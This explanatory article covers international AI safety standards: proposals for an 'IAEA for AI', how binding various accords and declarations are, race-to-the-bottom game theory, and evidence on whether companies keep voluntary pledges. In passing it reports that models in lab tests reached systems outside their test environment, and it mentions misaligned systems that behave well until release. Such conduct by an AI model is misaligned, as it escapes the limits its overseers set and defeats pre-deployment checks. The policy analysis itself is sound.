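# International AI safety standards: enforcement, arms control and benefit sharing

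## What international AI safety standards are and who would enforce them

International AI safety standards are rules that apply in more than one country and cover how developers build, test and release AI systems. Governments may negotiate them, an international organisation may publish them, or companies may jointly commit to following them. They mainly concern the most capable systems, because misuse or failure of one could cause harm far from its developer's country.

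Much of the debate borrows from nuclear diplomacy, usually from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The IAEA has promoted civilian nuclear technology, inspected it and published safety standards since 1957. AI has no comparable agency or treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that international proposals to control AI through its computing hardware were still concepts or in early negotiation.

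### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since been surpassed. Regulators often identify frontier models by their training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of its predecessor GPT-2.

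A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose and report serious incidents. Governments use compute as a stand-in for danger, Belfield explains, because they can know the size of a training run beforehand but often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

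A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Most members of the NPT have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and any of them that builds one breaks international law even if no penalty follows. An advisory standard is a published rule that nobody is legally obliged to follow. One example is the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards. The Institute for Law & AI's 2023 literature review *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, describes it as non-enforceable but internationally recognised. A government can still copy an advisory standard into its own law, which makes it binding on companies there.

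Enforcement means that someone with the power and will to act imposes consequences on a violator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has not certified.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to a rule, using methods the other parties trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which rival countries agree to restrict the size of new training runs. Each country needs evidence that its rivals are not secretly exceeding the limit. Enforcement depends on such evidence, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, but governments can know of a breach and still do nothing.

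Alignment verification is a different kind of check, meant to establish before deployment that an AI system will pursue the aims its developers intend. Suppose a government wants an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to run part of its administration. Testers can learn a good deal about what the agent is able to do. It is much harder to establish whether the agent will keep to its developers' aims in situations the testers never tried, and no accepted method yet does so. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives one reason: current training methods depend on people judging whether a system's behaviour is desirable, which they can do for a paragraph of text but find harder as the behaviour grows more complicated. For now, therefore, no developer could meet a treaty requirement to prove alignment. O'Keefe suggests starting instead with tests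 of each model for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment.

### Safety standards, arms control and benefit sharing

Safety standards govern how developers build and test AI systems. In Belfield's sketch, a company would notify its government before a frontier training run and later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. Independent testers would examine the model before release. Under such rules, a developer may build as powerful a system as it likes, provided it passes the tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same distinction between mandatory testing and direct limits on capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

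Arms control limits what anyone may build or use. About the simplest version is a cap on the compute used to train a model, which the parties can relax by raising the number. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a cap and notes that most proposals envisage eventually lifting the limits, since broad restrictions also give up the benefits of further development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. It would postpone AI far beyond human ability and restrict the research that leads there, while still allowing safe AI for narrow purposes. It argues that inspectors could police this research because likely only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement,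 because the political will for all of it does not exist today.

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI models, computing power, skills or revenue, often in return for accepting rules. O'Keefe lists possible forms, including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, and cash.

*Chips for Peace* proposes one agreement that would contain all three. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home. Those likely to gain most from the technology would fund programmes to share its benefits with the others, especially in the Global South. Together, members would keep advanced chips, and perhaps large amounts of cloud computing, from outsiders who might undercut the agreement. An intergovernmental organisation would publish common safety standards, which each member would write into its own law. The organisation's experts and the other members would check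 how well each member had done this. A member that fell short would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe says explicitly that the international standards would not directly bind states. Any force they had would come from whoever controls the chip supply. In 2024 O'Keefe credited the United States and its democratic allies with more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, but noted that China was trying to build an independent one. If China succeeded, the threat of expulsion would presumably weaken. Sharing benefits could weaken it too, because a country that had already received chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might leave the agreement and keep them.

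Belfield divides similar work between two institutions. An international AI agency would set standards, inspect and share benefits. A separate "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

### States and companies

Companies build most frontier AI, but treaties bind states, so a company cannot normally breach one. An international rule therefore reaches a company through its government, which passes a statute and gives a regulator the power to enforce it.

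Suppose a treaty required notice of every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that exceeded that threshold without giving notice would break the law only if its country had made notice a legal requirement. If the country had not, its government would be in breach of the treaty.

The small number of companies makes enforcement easier. Belfield expects that international governance could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest. Enforcement is more likely to fail at the level of national governments, which would have to regulate these companies. O'Keefe warns that states may go easy on their national champions for security reasons, and that asking a state to regulate its own AI projects may be harder than asking it to regulate private firms.

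Proposals for international AI bodies differ on how directly the body should oversee companies. In a 2023 proposal summarised by the Institute for Law & AI, Trager and colleagues call for an organisation that certifies jurisdictions. Other countries would impose trade barriers on uncertified jurisdictions and on any jurisdiction whose supply chains included AI from them. National regulators would oversee the firms, which should make it easier to keep trade secrets within each country. Belfield's agency would monitor firms and data centres, perhaps with its own inspectors, though Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Ho's co-authors, has gone further and proposed a global body for generative AI that could make binding decisions on companies, including orders to halt a model's use. States would first have to grant it that authority.

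A government can also influence companies abroad on its own, without a treaty, by regulating its own market or withholding chips. Companies can make promises directly, as sixteen did around the Seoul AI summit of 2024.

### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became prominent in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. They proposed that, above some threshold of capability or compute, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits of this sort below the threshold.

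Three weeks later, at a press briefing on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (United Nations, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the nuclear agency for its expertise and for having some regulatory functions, "even if limited", and added that only member states could create such a body. By July he was less specific about the model. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity along the lines of the IAEA, ICAO or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These bodies are very different, since the IPCC assesses science and has no power over anyone.

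Guterres also named two features of AI that weaken the nuclear comparison. AI tools can cross borders leaving very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Belfield agrees that a finished model can leave little trace but argues that producing one does not, because production takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. Belfield acknowledges that this argument depends on frontier systems continuing to need enormous training runs.

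Belfield dates the original proposal to mid-2023. The Institute for Law & AI's review lists earlier, related proposals, including Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's for a "global watchdog agency" with authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts at artificial general intelligence.

### Which institutions advise and which enforce

Two catalogues from 2023 set out the options for international AI institutions. Ho and colleagues describe four idealised institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. The Institute for Law & AI sorted 49 proposals for new institutions, including Ho's four, under seven models.

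| Model in the Institute for Law & AI's review | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | Familiar precedent | Power over states or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Advises |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None | G7 and OECD, two clubs of mostly rich countries | Advises, sometimes through soft law (advisory standards that states adopt) |
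| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO | Sets standards; some versions certify and monitor |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, where it monitors compliance | IAEA inspections | Inspects, licenses or prohibits |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks, ministries and regulators | Warns and coordinates |
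| International joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | None, unless it claims a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None directly, but it can attach conditions to access |

The categories overlap, and even a joint research project can limit national sovereignty. One proposal in the review, Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium", would run the world's only advanced AI facility and rely on a global moratorium above a compute threshold to keep everyone else out.

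Monitoring can also be more or less intrusive. Ho and colleagues place self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, at the mild end. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, go further and check whether a jurisdiction has adopted good rules. Putting inspectors in data centres would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

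Even the most powerful institution that Ho and colleagues describe would not impose penalties. They list eight functions that international bodies might perform, four of them under the heading "International Rulemaking and Enforcement": setting standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. States would impose the consequences that the paper discusses elsewhere, such as refusing AI imports from uncertified countries. Its only existing example of control over inputs is semiconductor export controls, which national governments run.

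A few proposals in the Institute for Law & AI's review would give international bodies their own enforcement power. Nindler's agency for safe AI research could in extreme cases call on the UN Security Council's power to authorise military action. Turchin and colleagues wanted a UN-backed control agency and conceded that it would be "functionally equivalent to a world government". The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead expects a much less orderly set of institutions spread across several functions. In that case, there may be no single authority over the body that writes a standard, the inspectors who check compliance and the governments that punish breaches.

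## How to tell how much force a commitment has

Since 2023 governments and AI companies have signed declarations, codes of conduct, accords and a treaty on AI. The titles of these texts are a poor guide to their force, since companies can be free to ignore something called a "commitment" and a treaty can contain promises too vague to break. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the text create a legal duty?
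2. Is its wording precise enough for someone to recognise a breach?
3. Can an outside body decide what the wording means?
4. Does anyone check whether the parties comply?
5. Does anything happen to a party that does not?

In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) grade international rules on the first three questions, which they call obligation, precision and delegation. They leave out whether states comply so that researchers can test whether more legalized rules work better. Anyone judging an AI agreement also needs to know about compliance, so the last two questions cover it.

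### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation means that a rule legally binds its parties. A state that breaks a legal promise and injures another owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion, for example by withdrawing trade concessions. If the promise was not legally binding, the injured state can only complain or apply political pressure. Negotiators usually make clear which kind of promise they intend. For example, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War agreement on European security, specifies that it cannot be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

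Many binding texts let the parties limit or end their obligations. The UN's climate convention requires countries to act on greenhouse gases, but lets them take their own priorities and circumstances into account. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and each party judges for itself whether they have.

Precision is how little room a rule leaves for interpretation. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction not to drive recklessly. The vague instruction works well enough within a country, where courts gradually settle what counts as reckless. Few international agreements have such courts, so the states bound by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. For example, Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the parties to negotiate "in good faith" on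 disarmament, and it is hard to say when a government has failed to do so.

A precise rule can still be weak. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour would slow down if told to "drive slowly", but a limit of 55 would not affect them. Similarly, a cap on training compute could be exact and still change nothing if it were higher than the amount any developer planned to use.

Delegation means the parties give someone else authority to interpret the rules, carry them out or settle disputes. The strongest form is a court whose decisions bind the parties. At the weak end, the parties bargain and each can reject any proposal without giving a legal reason.

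Abbott and colleagues rate a range of familiar arrangements, including these:

| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
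| World Bank; UN specialised agencies | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act; technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

They give legal obligation the most weight but warn against reading such a table as a strict ranking, and they don't claim that more legalization is better. The arms control treaties rank high on the scale even though the two superpowers gave no court power over them. A weak text can also be a first step, as it was for the ozone agreements. The 1985 convention was binding but required little specific action from its members, and the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later.

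A legally binding commitment may have no independent checks or penalties. For example, a treaty can let each member report on its own compliance and set no penalty for failing to comply. Checks can also exist without a legal duty, as when a company hires an auditor voluntarily.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's official term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text takes up one page, with a second for the signatures. Under its terms, as Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets them out, each company is to establish four layers of controls and audits:

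1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
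3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The immediate reason for the words about hacking was that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these disclosures.

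The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Abbott and colleagues consider a legal obligation different in kind from a purely moral one. The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. Existing law could still apply in limited cases. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit it never had might face a case over the false claim, but not over the missing audit.

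Some of the accord's wording is precise enough that an outsider could establish a breach, for example by checking whether a company has an external auditor or a board committee. It would be much harder to show that a company's internal controls were not "robust", the accord's term. Alignment is harder still to verify, because an auditor can confirm that a company monitors it but cannot yet certify that a model is aligned.

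No outside body has authority to interpret the accord. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out updated safety standards among themselves. The government has since become more involved through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that adopting the charter began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. That group could eventually become something like an interpreter. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

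The accord does best on checking, which is the purpose of three of its four layers. But each company chooses its own auditor, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see them. The task force is also building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety limits). This should give the government early warning, though how early will depend on how candid the companies are.

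The accord also carries no penalty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) said it leaves the policing to the companies. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that slow notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they named no sanction.

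### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

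These dates make the accord more precise. From 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a company that cannot name one will plainly have missed a deadline. But the pledges remain voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because companies may hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards to audit against. Abbott and colleagues consider wording like "will aim" a weak obligation even in a binding treaty. Their example is the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which requires members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies.

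Opinions of the accord differ mostly over what will come after it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, dismissed it in an interview, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She wanted Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

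The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies went from a one-page promise to tasks with set dates in just over nine weeks, which few legislatures could match. If the audits go ahead, lawmakers may also learn which checks are practical before writing them into a statute. For that, the companies would have to share the auditors' findings, which they have not yet promised to do.

### Other commitments compared

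Two years earlier, companies had made a promise more demanding than anything in the four layers of the White House accord. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, their own policies on which dangers they test for and what they do if they find them. Each company would define a level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model below that level. But each company sets its own threshold, and so largely decides what would count as a breach.

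The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code covers practices such as testing models and reporting their limitations, and lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. The OECD has since added a voluntary reporting scheme, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies' answers, but must rely on each company's own account of what it does.

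One of these texts, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Signatories must also ratify the convention before they are bound to carry it out, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

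The convention's duties have large gaps, even for countries that ratify it. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence, so it leaves out much of what worries people about competition between states. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a model may be or require a model to pass any test before release.

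The parties to the convention report to one another on their actions, and their joint conference can recommend how to interpret the text. If two parties disagree, they are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means. A breach would be unlawful, but the convention sets no penalties. By contrast, a company that breaks the EU's AI Act can be fined.

The United Nations has so far built institutions for discussing AI rather than setting rules for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's summary reports are to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so a government cannot breach them. They could still have an effect: the General Assembly has no formal power to make law, but Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can change what states expect of each other and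 lead to firmer agreements. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was largely aspirational, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later gave legal form to many of its ideas.

Two international organisations and 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration contains no concrete commitments, and the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

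Common Dreams quoted Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the same summit, as saying "we totally reject global governance of AI". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this rejection as part of the official American position. The United States still endorsed the declaration, presumably because it gave up nothing by doing so.

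*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that governments often prefer softer agreements for good reasons, because they are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to adjust when nobody yet knows which rules will work. All of these reasons apply to AI. The New Delhi text has no force as a restraint on Washington or Beijing, but it did bring both into one document that a later negotiation could build on.

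Two smaller texts followed later in the year. Six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text had no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The words "where appropriate" greatly weaken the promise on testing, since a company can refuse a test by saying it is not appropriate. Like the Paris Call, the Bridgetown Call of 23 November, which includes a proposal for shared computing, is an appeal rather than a treaty.

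| Commitment | Legal duty? | Precise enough to breach? | Outside interpreter? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | No | Mostly not | No | Companies report on themselves through the OECD | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | Partly: a company either publishes a framework or does not | No | Mainly the public, from what companies publish | No penalty |
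| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for countries that ratify, once in force | Partly: mostly broad principles | No court; the parties can issue recommendations | The parties, from each other's reports | A breach of international law, with no set penalty |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No | Sets no rules for developers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | No | No | Nobody | Nothing |
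| White House accord (2026) | No | Partly, and more so since December | Not yet; a government working group exists | Auditors whom the companies hire, and their boards | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call (2026) | No | Barely | No court or regulator | Outside testers "where appropriate" | No legal penalty |

Of the texts in the table, only the treaty imposes a legal duty, while the White House accord has the most explicit arrangements for checking the companies that build frontier models. No text combines the two, and none specifies a penalty.

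### Guterres's deadline and American opposition

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would provide the outside check that most of these texts lack. It would not by itself create a legal duty or a penalty, which governments would have to negotiate separately.

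A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Even the ozone negotiators, who already had a binding convention to build on, needed two years to produce the Montreal Protocol. Governments could more easily agree on a non-binding framework by the end of 2027 and add obligations later.

American opposition is probably a bigger obstacle than the schedule. At the UN in September, the same month as the White House accord, Trump had rejected global control of AI, and Kratsios's words in New Delhi show that this was settled policy. All six companies that signed the accord are American. If the United States stayed out of Guterres's framework, no treaty would oblige it to regulate them, and other governments would have to rely on the conditions they could set for companies selling in their own markets. The United States could still make the accord's four layers legally binding without an international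 body by passing its own law, but other countries would then have no say in how strictly it applied them.

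## Why competition pushes developers to deploy before alignment is verified

Voluntary promises such as the White House accord leave decisions about safety with the companies. A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives its rivals time to catch up or get ahead, so a safety rule has to give companies a stronger incentive to comply than to break it. Game theorists have tried to work out which incentives would be strong enough, and there is now some evidence of how companies behave in practice.

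Waiting for safety tests puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when the tests are slow. Anthropic (2026) gave an example in February when it explained a change to its safety policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they carry little risk, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned, so developers can only "verify" alignment by running the best available checks before deployment.

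### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early and very simple model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. The model has five variables:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c).** This is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
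- **The importance of capability (μ).** When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e).** This is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

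The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to solve is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions a disaster is now slightly more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

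s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

For example, if μ = 2 and enmity is full (e = 1), then with two teams s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. Each team is now less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins, but cutting corners helps it as much as before. If the five teams halve their enmity, the risk drops to 20 percent.

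The least intuitive result concerns information. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by taking fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must still take the second into account. It sets its safety at its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, which is just low enough that the runner-up would not find overtaking worth the extra danger. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety is 0.3 and a disaster is more likely than not.

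It can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own when capability matters little and enmity is low, although neither is ever safer than complete ignorance. More teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and the most capable of many teams is seldom weak.

The result is awkward for anyone designing an agreement, because most proposals rely on openness. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to keep what they know secret when enmity is high, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. However, their result is about knowledge of capability. The model has no regulator, and teams cannot make their caution depend on proof that a rival is being careful too. An inspector might avoid much of the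 problem by collecting capability figures in confidence and telling the other labs only whether each had complied.

Later models look more closely at who is ahead and what rivals know. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races between a leader and a laggard. A wide gap may not be safe even though the leader has time to be careful, because the laggard may be able to win only by taking risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how information affects such races. Whether a disclosure rule makes a race safer depends partly on how close the race is, because rivals who learn they are neck and neck have more reason to cut corners, while those who learn that one is far ahead may have less.

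### What a penalty would have to cost

A smaller game, with only two labs and invented numbers, illustrates how much a lab can lose by complying. Two equally good labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either verify its model first or deploy at once. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one verifies, the lab that deploys at once wins with probability 0.8.

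Each lab loses 100 if there is an accident, whichever lab caused it. The probability of an accident is 0.2 if the winner skipped verification and 0.05 if it didn't. If both labs verify, each can expect 50 from the prize minus 5 for accidents, or 45. If both deploy without verifying, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30. If only one skips verification, it wins with probability 0.8, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17. The lab that skipped verification can then expect 80 − 17 = 63, and the lab that verified can expect 20 − 17 = 3.

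| One lab's expected payoff | Rival verifies | Rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| It verifies | 45 | 3 |
| It deploys at once | 63 | 30 |

Each lab does better by deploying at once, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and end up with 30 each instead of the 45 each they would have had if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither lab is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

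Suppose a regulator penalises any lab that skips verification. If the rival verifies, a lab gains 63 − 45 = 18 by deploying at once, so an expected penalty above 18 makes mutual verification stable. If the rival deploys at once, a lab gains 30 − 3 = 27 by doing the same, so an expected penalty above 27 makes verifying the best choice whatever the rival does.

Between 18 and 27, the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other. Each lab will verify if it expects the other to, but two suspicious labs will still deploy immediately. In this range, a regulator could do a lot of good just by giving each lab reliable evidence about the other.

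The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so better detection allows smaller fines:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to keep mutual verification stable | Fine needed to make verifying best in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Above 60 | Above 90 |
| 90% | Above 20 | Above 30 |

When detection is poor, the regulator has to threaten a fine almost as large as the prize. Few governments are likely to impose such a fine on a national champion, and the company might not be able to pay it.

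The thresholds also rise with the size of the prize. If the prize doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, they go from 18 and 27 to 48 and 57, so a fine fixed in a statute could soon become too small in a fast-growing industry. A higher accident cost lowers the thresholds. A lab that expected an accident to cost it more than 250 would have no reason to be the first to skip verification, even without a fine. But if it expected its rival to deploy anyway, it would hold back only if the cost exceeded 1,000, because its own caution would then do little to prevent an accident.

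*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues against treating a race as inevitable. It argues that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators can step in. In the game, each of these lowers a developer's payoff from having an accident or skipping verification.

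The paper also lists five conditions that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to the four payoffs. Labs cooperate more readily when they gain a lot by all being careful (the payoff of 45), lose little if a rival cheats (3), gain little by cheating (63) and suffer badly if nobody is careful (30). The fifth condition is trust that others will cooperate. Joint safety research and outside scrutiny could improve several of these conditions at once.

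Customers and courts guard against some harms better than others. They respond well when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because they can see the damage and trace it. They offer much less protection against the harms that verification is mainly meant to catch: a rare catastrophe that would cost far more than any company could pay, or a misaligned system that behaves well until after its release.

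### Whether companies keep their promises

The race models suggest that when nobody checks, companies will neglect promises that slow them down. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence. Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, or runs a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator.

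The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero.

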